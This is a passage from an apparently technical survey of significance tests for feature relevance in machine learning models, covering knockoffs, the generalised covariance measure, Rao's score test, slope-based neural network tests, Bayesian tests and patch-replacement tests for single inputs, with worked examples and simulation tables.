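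The test's results can differ sharply from a ranking by attribution. Tansey and colleagues reanalysed data on how cancer cells respond to the drug PLX4720. The original researchers had ranked genomic features by the size of their coefficients. Tansey and colleagues tested 873 features with a target false discovery rate of 20%. The top-ranked feature, a mutation in the gene BRAF, had a p-value of at most 0.00001. But the fourth had a p-value of 0.997, and only five of the top ten were significant. Another 33 significant features ranked below the top ten, one of them 672nd.

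### Knockoffs

For a large number of features, knockoffs need only one model fit in total. They produce a list of findings with a bounded false discovery rate, without a p-value for each feature. The procedure of Candès and colleagues is as follows:

1. Without using the response, create a knockoff of every feature. Exchanging any set of features with their own knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
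2. Fit one model to the features and knockoffs together, treating both alike.
3. For each feature, compute $W_j$, its importance minus that of its knockoff. In a lasso regression, this can be the difference between the absolute values of the two coefficients.
4. Find the smallest threshold $t > 0$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q,$$

and report the features with $W_j \ge t$.

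Mehrabi and Rossi's swap test needs an upper bound on how far two real features are from being exchangeable, whereas a knockoff is exchangeable with its original by construction. If the original adds no information about the response, the model cannot distinguish the two, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with $W_j \le -t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant features have reached $t$ by chance. If 30 features have $W_j \ge t$ and two have $W_j \le -t$, the ratio is $(1 + 2)/30$, and the analyst can report all 30 at a target of 10%. Because of the 1 in the numerator, the procedure must report at least ten features or none at that target, so it is a poor choice for an analyst who expects only three or four relevant features.

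Requiring the joint distribution to survive every exchange is demanding. The knockoff of physics must have the same correlation with real mathematics marks as real physics marks do, so shuffling the physics column won't produce one. For normal features with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, Candès and colleagues draw knockoffs so that features and knockoffs together have the covariance matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \Sigma & \Sigma - \operatorname{diag}(s) \\ \Sigma - \operatorname{diag}(s) & \Sigma \end{pmatrix}.$$

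With standardised features, $1 - s_j$ is the correlation between feature $j$ and its own knockoff. A low correlation makes it easier to tell a relevant feature from its knockoff, but $s$ is limited because the matrix must remain a valid covariance matrix. If the two marks have a correlation of 0.6 and the same $s$, then $s$ can be at most 0.8, so each mark has a correlation of at least 0.2 with its knockoff. If their correlation is 0.95, $s$ can be at most 0.1, so each knockoff is almost a copy of the original and the procedure has very little power to find either mark.

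Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data from 1,917 patients with Crohn's disease and 2,996 healthy people. They grouped 377,749 genetic variants into 71,145 clusters of correlated variants and tested one representative of each. At a target of 10%, they made 18 discoveries on average, compared with nine in the original analysis, which had tested variants one at a time. A run took about six hours. Knockoffs are random, so they repeated the analysis ten times with new ones. Across the ten runs, 38 clusters appeared at least once, but only five appeared every time. A much larger study had independently found four of those five. (The same logic extends to knockoffs of training examples.)

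### No test without assumptions

The holdout test, knockoffs and the original randomisation test all require knowledge of the distribution of the features. The theorem that Chiu and colleagues cited, from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, explains why some such knowledge is necessary. For continuous distributions and any sample size, a test that rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever conditional independence is true also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ whenever it is false. Such a test has no more power than rejecting at random with probability $\alpha$.

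The proof works by hiding one feature inside another. Suppose that physics marks affect grades among students with the same mathematics mark. We can cut off each mathematics mark after ten decimal places and append the digits of the student's physics mark. A mathematics mark of 0.4172839506 and a physics mark of 0.83 become a mathematics mark of 0.417283950683. The new marks are so close to the old ones that a test will almost always give the same result on both datasets. But the new mathematics mark contains the physics mark, so physics adds no further information about grades and the null hypothesis is true. A test that rejects true null hypotheses at most 5% of the time can therefore reject at most about 5% of the time on the original data, where physics does affect grades. The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous. It also handles tests that are sensitive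 to distant decimal places, by showing that at least one of many possible ways to hide the digits will work.

It is implausible that mathematics marks encode physics marks in their eleventh decimal place, but the theorem shows that no amount of data can exclude such cases, so a test must exclude them by assumption. The difficulty also disappears when the other features take only a few values. If mathematics is graded only pass or fail, the university can test the influence of physics marks separately among students who passed and students who failed, then combine the results.

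Randomisation tests and knockoffs exclude these cases by assuming that the analyst knows how the features are distributed. If the analyst estimates the distribution instead, the guarantee becomes approximate, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. In one simulation by Candès and colleagues, knockoffs did almost as well with an estimated covariance matrix that was off by nearly 50% as with the true matrix. As they made the estimate fit the sample too closely, knockoffs lost power but never exceeded the target for false discoveries. But when Tansey, Wang and colleagues estimated the distribution of each feature with boosted decision trees in *Black Box FDR* (2018), their randomisation test exceeded its 10% target in small samples.

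In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) train a neural network to generate knockoffs, which requires only unlabelled data. They score the network on how closely the joint distribution of features and knockoffs stays the same when features are swapped with their knockoffs. The analyst doesn't need a formula for the features' distribution, but still has to learn that distribution well enough from examples.

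### Multiplying two residuals

Shah and Peters propose a test that requires less than a full distribution. The analyst fits two regressions with any method, one predicting the tested feature from the other features and one predicting the response from the same features. Write $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the fitted functions. For each observation, multiply the two residuals:

$$R_i = \left(x_{ij} - \hat f(x_{i,-j})\right)\left(y_i - \hat g(x_{i,-j})\right).$$

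The generalised covariance measure is the average of these products divided by its standard error:

$$T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i^2 - \bar R^2}}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, $T$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples if the regressions are good enough. In the university example, a positive product means that a student's physics mark and grade were both higher, or both lower, than the mathematics mark predicts. If the products for 400 students have an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, then $T = 20 \times 0.1/0.8 = 2.5$, and the two-sided p-value is 0.012.

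The regressions need not be very accurate, because their errors enter mainly as a product. Let $\varepsilon$ be the part of the feature that the other features can't predict, and $\xi$ the corresponding part of the response. Let $e_f$ and $e_g$ be the errors of the two fitted functions. Then

$$R = (\varepsilon + e_f)(\xi + e_g) = \varepsilon\xi + \varepsilon e_g + \xi e_f + e_f e_g.$$

Under the null hypothesis, $\varepsilon\xi$ averages to zero. The terms $\varepsilon e_g$ and $\xi e_f$ also average to approximately zero, because each multiplies unpredictable noise by an error that depends on the other features. Only $e_f e_g$ can shift the average systematically away from zero.

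Suppose there are 10,000 observations, $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are independent with standard deviation 1, and each regression has a typical error of 0.05. The product $e_f e_g$ can shift the average by at most 0.0025. The standard error is 0.01, so $T$ moves by at most a quarter of a standard error, which barely affects the p-value. If the analyst adjusted only the response and multiplied its residual by the raw feature, the error of 0.05 would multiply a value of about 1, and $T$ could move by as much as five standard errors. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than $1/n$. This holds if each shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which standard methods achieve for a reasonably smooth function of one variable.

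Shah and Peters's theorem implies that the test must fail for some distributions, and they constructed examples. They made both the feature and the response equal to the same wavy function of a third variable $z$, namely $e^{-z^2/2}\sin(az)$, plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. The null hypothesis is true for every $a$, but a large $a$ makes the waves too narrow for a regression to fit. For each of the sample sizes 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a value of $a$ at which the test rejected more than 5% of the time. If both regressions miss the waves completely, a rough calculation gives a residual covariance of about 0.29 and an average $T$ of about 2.2 with 100 observations. The test would then reject a true null hypothesis about 60% of the time.

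The test also has no power when the feature and the response are dependent but their covariance averages to zero. For example, if the response is the square of a standard normal feature plus noise, and the other features are irrelevant, the products average to zero. An analyst who suspects this can also test the square of the feature, and Shah and Peters provide a version of the test that takes the largest of several such statistics.

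Testing whether the residuals are independent, rather than just uncorrelated, would catch the squared feature, but it can reject true null hypotheses. Suppose $z$ controls how noisy both the feature and the response are. Their residuals will tend to be large for the same observations, even though the feature adds no information about the response once $z$ is known. Shah and Peters included such a case among five settings with a true null hypothesis and 50 to 400 observations. Unlike the test of independent residuals, their own test could control its error rate once the samples were large enough to fit the regressions.

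### Comparing losses with and without the feature

A more direct approach is to train one model with the feature and another without it, then compare their losses on held-out data. Leave-one-covariate-out tests do this ("covariate" is another word for feature). Retraining lets the second model make up for the missing feature by relying more on related ones, which a fixed model with a masked input can't do.

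Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, test whether the best possible predictor with the feature has a lower expected loss than the best possible predictor without it. Their null hypothesis is that the two expected losses are equal. They distinguish this from the hypothesis in leave-one-covariate-out tests, which concerns the two models that the analyst fitted to a particular dataset.

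The meaning of this hypothesis depends on the loss. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, the hypothesis is equivalent to conditional independence. With classification error, it is weaker. Suppose a high physics mark raises a student's probability of passing from 0.7 to 0.9. The best guess is "pass" either way, so knowing the mark improves the predicted probabilities but doesn't reduce the number of wrong guesses. Whatever the loss, a significant result is evidence against conditional independence.

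The obvious statistic is the average difference between the two models' losses on $m$ held-out observations, divided by its standard error. This statistic can degenerate under the null hypothesis, where the best predictors with and without the feature have the same expected loss and are typically the same function. As the training set grows, both fitted models approach that function, and their losses become equal on every observation. The average and the standard deviation of the differences then both go to zero, and so do the statistic's numerator and denominator. The numerator reflects only the difference between the two models' fitting errors, which is not guaranteed to be small compared with the denominator.

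For example, suppose the model with the feature has a loss 0.001 lower on average, only because its training went a little better. If the differences in loss have a standard deviation of 0.02 over 2,000 held-out observations, the standard error is 0.00045. The test statistic is then −2.2 and the one-sided p-value is 0.013, even though the feature is irrelevant.

Dai and colleagues offer two fixes. The first adds independent random noise to each difference so that the standard deviation can't shrink to zero. In the example, noise with standard deviation 0.1 would raise the standard error to 0.0023, and the expected statistic would be only −0.44. The second evaluates the two models on separate halves of the held-out data. Their losses then no longer cancel observation by observation, so ordinary variation in the losses keeps the standard error away from zero.

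They checked both repairs on simulated data in which the tested features were irrelevant, using neural networks and a nominal level of 5%. These were the rejection rates:

| Version of the test | 2,000 observations | 6,000 observations | 10,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same held-out data, no added noise | 8.3% | 10.9% | 19.3% |
| Same held-out data, added noise | 5.7% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Separate halves | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

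The test got worse with more data when neither repair was used. Both repairs reduce power because they also increase the standard error for relevant features, and using separate halves reduces it far more than adding noise. In another simulation with 10,000 observations, Dai and colleagues tested three sets of relevant features. For the set hardest to detect, the test with added noise missed the effect 11% of the time, and the test with separate halves missed it 81% of the time.

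The test with added noise also needs a training set that is large relative to the held-out set. More held-out data shrinks the standard error but not the difference in fitting error, which eventually becomes the larger of the two. One of their rules for splitting the data is very cautious, assigning 98,336 of 100,000 observations to training and only 1,664 to the test. Their less cautious rule shuffles the tested features to create data where the null hypothesis should be true, then looks for a split and a noise level that keep false rejections below 5%. This check is only approximate because shuffling also removes any dependence between the tested features and the others.

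The approach doesn't require a model of how the features are distributed, which would be hard to obtain for images, and it can test many features at once. Dai and colleagues masked part of every image in a set of handwritten sevens and nines. The p-value was about $10^{-13}$ for a region where the two digits visibly differ, and 0.17 and 0.33 for two regions where they don't.

They then tested parts of the face in 11,709 photographs, each labelled with one of seven expressions. The p-value was 0.001 for the mouth and 0.69 for the nose. It was 0.16 for the left eye and 0.36 for the right eye, but 0.006 for both eyes together. Dai and colleagues suggest that each eye was partly redundant because the other contained much the same information, as with the two entries for floor area. An analyst who tested only one eye at a time could have wrongly concluded that the eyes don't help to recognise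 expressions.

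## Testing the slope of a fitted network

The slope of a fitted model with respect to a feature directly measures that feature's influence. It is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes and the other inputs stay fixed. Training software already computes derivatives, so slopes are easy to obtain. But a slope fitted to a finite sample is almost never exactly zero, even for an irrelevant feature, so an analyst needs to know how large it could be by chance. In linear regression, analysts use the t-test for this. For neural networks, statisticians have tried large-sample theory, resampling and Bayesian methods.

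### Rao's score test

An older test uses the slope of the likelihood rather than the slope of the output. C. R. Rao proposed it in 1948. To decide whether a model needs another feature, the analyst holds the new coefficient at zero, fits the other parameters, and adds up the likelihood scores of all observations, including the entry for the new coefficient. If that coefficient really is zero, the log-likelihood should be nearly flat in its direction. With $U$ for the total score, the statistic is

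$$S = U^{\top} I^{-1} U,$$

where the Fisher information $I$ is the covariance matrix that the total score would have if the model were true. Under the null hypothesis, $S$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom per coefficient tested. (This is the distribution of a sum of that many squared standard normal variables.) The analyst never has to fit the larger model.

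Suppose 100 of 200 students took a preparatory course. Of these 70 passed the year, compared with 50 of the other 100. A logistic regression with only an intercept gives every student a probability of 0.6. Each entry of $U$ is the sum of the errors times a feature. The intercept's entry is zero, because the fit has already made it so. The entry for the course is $70 \times 0.4 - 30 \times 0.6 = 10$. Each student contributes $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ to the information, times the products of the student's features, so

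$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I = 0.24\begin{pmatrix} 200 & 100 \\ 100 & 100 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 48 & 24 \\ 24 & 24 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \frac{10^2}{12} \approx 8.3.$$

The 12 comes from inverting the whole matrix, which accounts for the intercept being estimated from the same data. The p-value is 0.004. Like the generalised covariance measure, the test multiplies errors by a feature, but it relies on the logistic model for its variance.

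### The link to influence functions

Koh and Liang's influence function also puts an inverse matrix between two gradients. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, each gradient is a likelihood score with the sign reversed. Write $s(z)$ for the likelihood score of one example and $F$ for the Fisher information per example. When the curvature $H$ equals $F$, the influence function becomes

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\,s(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} F^{-1} s(z).$$

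In logistic regression the two matrices are identical. In other models they agree in large samples if the model is correctly specified. Since $U$ is the sum of the scores and $I = nF$, Rao's statistic is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s(z_i)^{\top} F^{-1} s(z_j).$$

This is the same bilinear form, added up over all pairs of training examples, with every score computed at the null hypothesis.

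The p-value for the sum doesn't apply to a single pair. $U$ adds up many independent scores that average zero under the null hypothesis, so $U$ is approximately normal and $S$ is approximately chi-square. An influence multiplies only two scores, so it need not be close to chi-square. Suppose a model correctly gives every student a 95% chance of passing. A student who fails has a score of −0.95 for the intercept, the information is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, and the form applied to this student twice gives $0.9025/0.0475 = 19$. A chi-square table would give a p-value of about 0.00001, although one student in twenty fails.

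The hypotheses also differ. The null hypothesis in Rao's test is that a coefficient is zero in the population. The corresponding hypothesis for influence, that removing a training example changes nothing, is false for almost every example in a fitted model, because two scores rarely cancel exactly. A p-value for influence therefore needs another source of variation, such as new samples or new training runs.

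Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, wanted to recognise images unlike the training data, and started from Rao's statistic for a single image. The information matrix would have taken up about 7,700 terabytes for one model with 44 million parameters, so they used the size of the gradient in each layer instead. They fitted normal distributions to the logarithms of these sizes on held-out images, and used those distributions rather than a chi-square table to measure how unusual a new image was.

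### The average squared slope

Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, test the slope of the output. They assume that the response equals an unknown function $f_0$ of the features plus noise, and their null hypothesis for feature $j$ is

$$H_0: \; \lambda_j = \int \left[\partial_j f_0(x)\right]^2 \mu(dx) = 0,$$

where $\partial_j f_0(x)$ is the slope of $f_0$ in the direction of feature $j$. The weights $\mu$ determine which regions count most. If $\mu$ is the distribution of the features, the natural estimate is the average squared slope of the fitted network $f_n$ over the observations:

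$$\hat\lambda_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\partial_j f_n(x_i)\right]^2.$$

In a linear model, the average squared slope is the squared coefficient. Squaring stops positive and negative slopes from cancelling. If the response is the square of a feature that is uniform between −1 and 1, the slope averages zero but the squared slope averages 4/3. The generalised covariance measure would miss this feature.

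Squaring also complicates the distribution of the statistic. If the true slope at some point is $b$ and the fitted slope is $b + e$, the squared fitted slope is $b^2 + 2be + e^2$. For a relevant feature, the term $2be$ dominates the error when $e$ is small, and a normal approximation works. Under the null hypothesis, $b = 0$, so this term vanishes and only $e^2$ is left. Horel and Giesecke therefore need a second-order expansion, because a first-order one would give a limit of exactly zero.

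In linear regression, $e$ is a single normal error, and its square is proportional to a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. In a network, the error is an entire function. Horel and Giesecke write that function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency with random coefficients. The average squared slope then becomes a weighted sum of squared coefficients. Their limit for the rescaled statistic is

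$$\frac{B^2}{\sum_i \chi_i^2/d_i^2}\;\sum_i \frac{\alpha_{ij}^2}{d_i^4}\,\chi_i^2,$$

where each $\chi_i^2$ is an independent chi-square variable with one degree of freedom. The factor $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how steep wave $i$ is in the direction of feature $j$, and $d_i$ is large for waves that oscillate quickly, so smooth waves count most. $B$ is a bound on the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives. Horel and Giesecke call this limit a mixture of chi-square distributions.

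No table exists for this distribution, so they simulate it in two ways:

- The series method cuts off the sum after a limited number of waves, draws the chi-square variables 10,000 times, and takes the 95th percentile as the threshold for a test at the 5% level. Since $B$ is unknown, they add pure noise features to the data, refit the network, and set $B$ from the largest statistic among them.
- The discretisation method generates 500 networks with random weights and draws a normal value for each, with a variance equal to the network's average squared output. The network with the highest value stands in for the error function, and its average squared slope is one draw from the limit. They repeat this 10,000 times too.

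### What the simulation and the house prices showed

Horel and Geisecke simulated eight independent features, seven of which affected the response through squares, products, a cosine, an exponential and one small linear term. They trained a network with 25 hidden units on 100,000 observations and repeated the test on 250 datasets. Both versions of the test detected all seven relevant features every time. A t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only the feature with the linear term.

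For the irrelevant feature, the series method rejected in 35% of the datasets instead of 5%. Horel and Giesecke suggest that their approximation may underestimate the variance of the statistic. The discretisation method never rejected, and when they made some of the features correlated, it rejected in one of 250 datasets (0.4%). A test with a true 5% error rate would have rejected in about 12. The discretisation method was therefore conservative here, but the theory predicted neither method's error rate accurately. One likely reason is that 500 random networks are too small a sample of all functions of eight variables.

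The test had perfect power, but the relevant features were easy to detect. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and in the worked dataset the weakest relevant feature had a statistic about 2,400 times that of the irrelevant one.

They then fitted a network with 150 hidden units to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, using 68 features and the discretisation method. The test statistic was largest for the previous sale price (1.64), land area (1.62) and month of sale (1.34). The floor area of the house came tenth, at 0.057. At the 5% level, 64 of the 68 features were significant, and the four exceptions all measured changes in median prices. With this much data, the test ruled out few features, and the ranking came from the size of the slopes.

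### Assumptions that large networks break

The proof requires a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded weights. The number of units can grow no faster than roughly the square root of the sample size. Training must also come close to the best possible fit, and nobody can check this for a large network.

The features must have a density that is positive throughout a box, so that every combination of values can occur. The house data don't satisfy this. The month of sale takes only twelve values, and the features include the assessed values of the land, the buildings and the whole property. The value of the whole property is normally the sum of the other two. When it is, no two houses differ in only one of these three values, so the slope in any of them depends on how the network extrapolates.

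Finally, $f_0$ must be very smooth. With $d$ features, the theory requires its derivatives to be bounded up to order $\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 2$, which is 36 for the house data and 1,538 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2020), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extend the theory to several hidden layers. Their extension still requires bounded weights, a fixed depth and a smooth activation function, which excludes the popular ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). They found that only a few of about 800 possible predictors of stock returns were significant, and that no macroeconomic predictor was significant at the 1% level. Fallahgoul (2025), in *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests*, aims to bring the guarantees closer to current practice in deep learning.

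*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) accounts for the training process. For several architectures, it compares the statistics of irrelevant features after ten training steps to a normal distribution. In its simulations, the method controlled the false discovery rate only after enough training to give reasonable power.

Horel and Giesecke later moved from testing slopes to AICO, the masking test, which needs no large-sample theory. In ten simulated experiments by Giesecke and colleagues, each with 500,000 test observations, AICO selected all 12 relevant features every time and none of the seven irrelevant ones. But AICO tests only the fitted model, not $f_0$.

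### Shuffling and retraining

*Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (Mandel and Barnett, 2023) keeps the average squared slope as the test statistic but replaces the theory with resampling. Each round shuffles the tested feature's column, trains a new network on the altered data, and recomputes the statistic. After 500 rounds, the p-value is the share of these networks with a larger statistic than the original network. Because each round trains a new network, the comparison reflects training noise as well as sampling variation. Mandel and Barnett note that a variance formula would have to account for this noise separately.

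Another test checks whether a relationship is linear, in which case the slope should be constant. It creates data with a linear relationship by fitting a smooth additive model that is linear in the tested feature, shuffling the residuals among the observations, and adding them back to the fitted values. The network is then retrained on these data to measure how far its slopes follow a pattern. With 500 observations, the test rejected a true linear relationship 5% of the time. It detected a square and a cube every time, a sine wave 86% of the time and an absolute value 94%.

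With independent features, the test for any association rejected a true null hypothesis in 2.4% to 5.6% of simulations, at a nominal level of 5%. When Mandel and Barnett used correlations from data on children with concussion, the error rate rose to 9% when the average size of the correlations was 0.13 and to 32% when it was 0.60.

In linear regression, for example, if the other features explain 64% of a feature's variance, the standard error of its coefficient is 1/0.6, or 1.67, times what it would be if the feature were unrelated to them. A shuffled column is unrelated to the others, so its coefficients vary too little. Even if the feature has no effect, its real coefficient has about a 24% chance of exceeding a cutoff that only 5% of the shuffled coefficients exceed. Redrawing the feature from its distribution given the others, instead of shuffling it, would make the procedure a conditional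 randomisation test with a slope as its statistic.

The other obstacle is retraining, since testing all 68 features of the house data with 500 shuffles each would take 34,000 training runs. A test of one fixed model can use shuffling without retraining. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) gradually changes a property of an image, such as the colour of a cat's fur, and records the classifier's output at each step. It then shuffles the pairing of colours and outputs 10,000 times and compares the original average absolute slope with those from the shuffled pairings. A significant result shows that this classifier responds systematically to fur colour, but it doesn't show that fur colour helps to identify cats.

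### Bayesian tests

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each. The analyst chooses a prior distribution and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Each set of weights drawn from the posterior gives a slope for the feature, and the spread of these slopes measures how uncertain the slope is.

Liu (2019), in *Variable Selection with Rigorous Uncertainty Quantification using Deep Bayesian Neural Networks*, applies this to the average squared slope and selects a feature if a 95% posterior interval excludes zero. Since a squared slope is always positive, the interval would exclude zero for irrelevant features too, so Liu first subtracts an estimate of the bias. Liu proves that the intervals contain the true value 95% of the time in large samples, assuming that the network can represent the true function and that the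 noise level is known. But the variance in the theorem's normal limit is zero when the true slope is zero everywhere, which is the case where a test has to control false findings. The same problem led Horel and Giesecke to use a second-order expansion.

Liu's simulations were still encouraging. With 250 observations and five relevant features out of 200, the method reached an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for a permutation test with random forests and 0.31 for knockoffs with lasso regression. An F1 score of 1 means that a method selected all the relevant features and no others.

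Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, compute an evidence value for the null hypothesis that the slope is zero, instead of an interval. They estimate the posterior density of the slope, find all slopes with a higher density than zero has, and subtract their total probability from 1. Suppose the posterior is normal with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.2. Slopes between 0 and 0.6 have a higher density than zero has, and their total probability is 0.87, so the evidence value is 0.13.

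In this simple case the number equals a two-sided p-value for an estimate 1.5 standard errors from zero. In general it is not a p-value, because nothing ensures that it is calibrated. It depends on the prior and on an approximation that treats all the weights as independent. Liu and colleagues repeated Horel and Giesecke's simulation with much more noise. The irrelevant feature had an evidence value of 0.64 and the weak linear feature had one of 0.28. Anyone treating these as p-values would have missed the linear feature, but a bootstrap test gave it a p-value below 0.001.

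In a larger simulation, they used 100 features, 50 of them relevant. They report precision (the share of selected features that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant features selected). The approximate error rates below follow from these two figures. The other rows come from the simulations described above.

| Test | Data | Irrelevant features selected | Relevant features selected |
|---|---|---|---|
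| Horel and Giesecke, series | 100,000 observations, independent features | 35% | 100% |
| Horel and Giesecke, discretisation | 100,000 observations, independent features | 0% | 100% |
| Mandel and Barnett, any association | 500 observations, independent features | 2.4% to 5.6% | depends on signal strength |
| Mandel and Barnett, any association | 500 observations, strongly correlated features | 32% | not applicable |
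| Liu and colleagues, slopes | 10,000 observations, independent features | 0% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues, slopes | 1,000 observations, independent features | about 18% | 84% |
| Linear t-test, for comparison | the same 1,000 observations | about 6% | 54% |

The tests can't be ranked by power because the simulations differ too much in noise and difficulty, but their false positive rates are easier to compare. The linear t-test came close to its nominal level of 5%. Mandel and Barnett's was the only network test that also did, and only when the features were independent. The Bayesian test found far more relevant features than the t-test in the small sample, but it also selected about three times as many irrelevant ones.

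### Slopes in one region or at one point

The posterior also allows narrower tests. A global test uses slopes over all the data, a local test uses only those in a chosen region, and a single-instance test uses the slope at one observation. For example, if the response is zero when a feature is negative and equals the feature when it is positive, the feature is significant globally but not among observations with negative values.

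Liu and colleagues take the median of the single-instance evidence values as the global result, so a feature that matters for only a fifth of patients can go unnoticed, as it can in AICO. The single-instance results would reveal such a feature. In data on the heating needs of 768 buildings, the evidence values for one window feature were close to 1 for buildings without glazing, where the feature is zero, and more spread out for the other buildings.

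But a feature can influence predictions even if its slope is zero at one point. In the simulation that Liu and colleagues borrowed from Horel and Giesecke, the response depends on the cosine of one feature. The cosine is flat near zero, so the single-instance test correctly finds little slope there. Moving the feature from 0 to 1 still lowers the response by 0.46.

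## Testing which parts of one input mattered

A slope at one point describes only the effect of small changes. Replacing part of an input, such as a patch of an image or a word in a review, can reveal larger effects. It also suits the common need to explain one particular output.

Burns and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind need their own error control. In their example, an oncologist uses a model that recommends a treatment from data on a tumour's genes and lists the genes behind the recommendation. Because the activity levels of different genes are highly correlated, the list may include genes that the model did not use. The oncologist might then distrust a sound recommendation, or believe that the model had identified those genes as drivers of the cancer.

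Burns and colleagues test whether the model's output is surprisingly high compared with the outputs after uninformative replacements. Testing conditional independence with the model's output in place of the response would not help, because the null hypothesis would be false for every feature. A neural network computes its output from all the features, so changing any of them nearly always changes the output at least slightly.

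### Two tests with replacements

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input, $S$ the patch under test and $x_{-S}$ everything else. The analyst chooses a distribution $Q$ that generates replacements for the patch given the rest of the input, and a statistic $T$ of the output. For the sheep that a classifier labelled as a dog, $T$ could be the logit for "dog", which is the raw score before the model converts it into a probability. Write $\tilde{x}$ for the input with a replaced patch. The null hypothesis treats the observed $T(f(x))$ as a draw from some distribution, that of $T(f(X))$, and is

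$$H_0: \; P\left(T(f(X)) > u\right) \le P\left(T(f(\tilde{x})) > u\right) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the real patch comes from a source that produces high outputs no more often than the replacements do. Both tests compute p-values for the boundary case, in which the two distributions are equal. High observed outputs are most likely in that case, so p-values calibrated there are calibrated under the whole null hypothesis.

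The Interpretability Randomization Test replaces the patch many times, runs the model on each altered input, and computes the p-value as the conditional randomisation test does. Suppose the original image gives a logit of 4.1 for "dog", and 3 of 99 replacements of the sheep's face give 4.1 or more. The p-value is then (1 + 3)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. When several patches are tested, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses their p-values to select which patches to report as findings.

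The One-Shot Feature Test replaces each patch only once and records the difference $z_i$ between the original statistic and the new one. If a patch is no different from its replacement, this difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so the analyst can select patches to report with the knockoff procedure's threshold rule, using $z_i$ in place of $W_j$. To test for changes in either direction, the analyst draws a second replacement and measures squared distances from the resulting output.

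The one-shot test requires far fewer generated images than the randomisation test. Burns and colleagues drew 222 patches by hand on 50 photographs and aimed for a false discovery rate of 20%. If only one of those patches mattered, the randomisation test could detect it only if its p-value was at most 0.2/222. Reaching a p-value that small takes 1,109 redraws per patch, or about 246,000 generated images in total, compared with 222 for the one-shot test.

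However, the one-shot test has a weaker guarantee than the randomisation test. It controls the false discovery rate if the differences $z_i$ are independent, but they may not be when patches of the same image interact. For independent inputs with at most $N$ patches each, Burns and colleagues prove a looser bound of $N$ times the target rate. With 222 patches on 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, so this bound is at least 100% and provides no guarantee. The randomisation test's p-values are calibrated for any number of redraws, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under many forms of positive dependence between them.

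### Simulations, photographs and film reviews

Burns and colleagues checked both tests on simulated inputs for which they knew which features mattered. In the simplest version, each feature had a 30% chance of coming from a normal distribution with mean 4 and otherwise came from one with mean 0. All the replacements also came from the distribution with mean 0. One model was a neural network that had learned to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other took 100 features in 50 pairs, and a pair contributed to the output only if both its values were at least 3 away from zero. The table gives the false discovery rate, followed by the share of important features found, for one-sided tests with a target false discovery rate of 20%.

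| Features | Model | Randomisation test | One-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Pairs with a threshold | 0.2%, 39% | 0.6%, 84% |
| Independent | Neural network | 13.9%, 98% | 21.2%, 96% |
| Correlated | Pairs with a threshold | 0%, 0% | 7.3%, 2.5% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 12.9%, 72% | 14.2%, 61% |

Only one rate exceeded the target, and only slightly. The randomisation test's 39% is probably due to its use of 100 redraws, which made 1/101 the smallest possible p-value. With 100 features, at least five had to reach that value before the test could report any. In most settings, both tests found more of the important features than popular attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP did at the same false discovery rate, even though Burns and colleagues gave those methods the best possible cutoffs, which a user would not know.

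The experiment on photographs used the image classifier Inception v3 and a generative model that fills gaps in images to produce the replacements. The one-shot test marked 72 of the 222 patches as important. In a photograph of two impalas, LIME marked the left one as important, but the one-shot test marked only the right one. Replacing the right impala with background greatly reduced the probability of the label "impala", while replacing the left one hardly changed it.

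They also tested 95,518 pieces of words in 1,000 film reviews, using a language model they had trained to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With a target of 15%, the test reported about 4% of the pieces, typically words such as "terrible" and "disappointed". These findings are plausible, but nobody knows which are correct.

### How the result depends on the replacements

The distribution $Q$ is part of the null hypothesis, so changing $Q$ changes which hypothesis is tested. If $Q$ were exactly the distribution of real patches given their surroundings, a real patch would be one more draw from $Q$, and the null hypothesis would be true by definition. Over many inputs, a test at the 0.05 level would then reject at most 5% of the time, however heavily the model relied on the patch.

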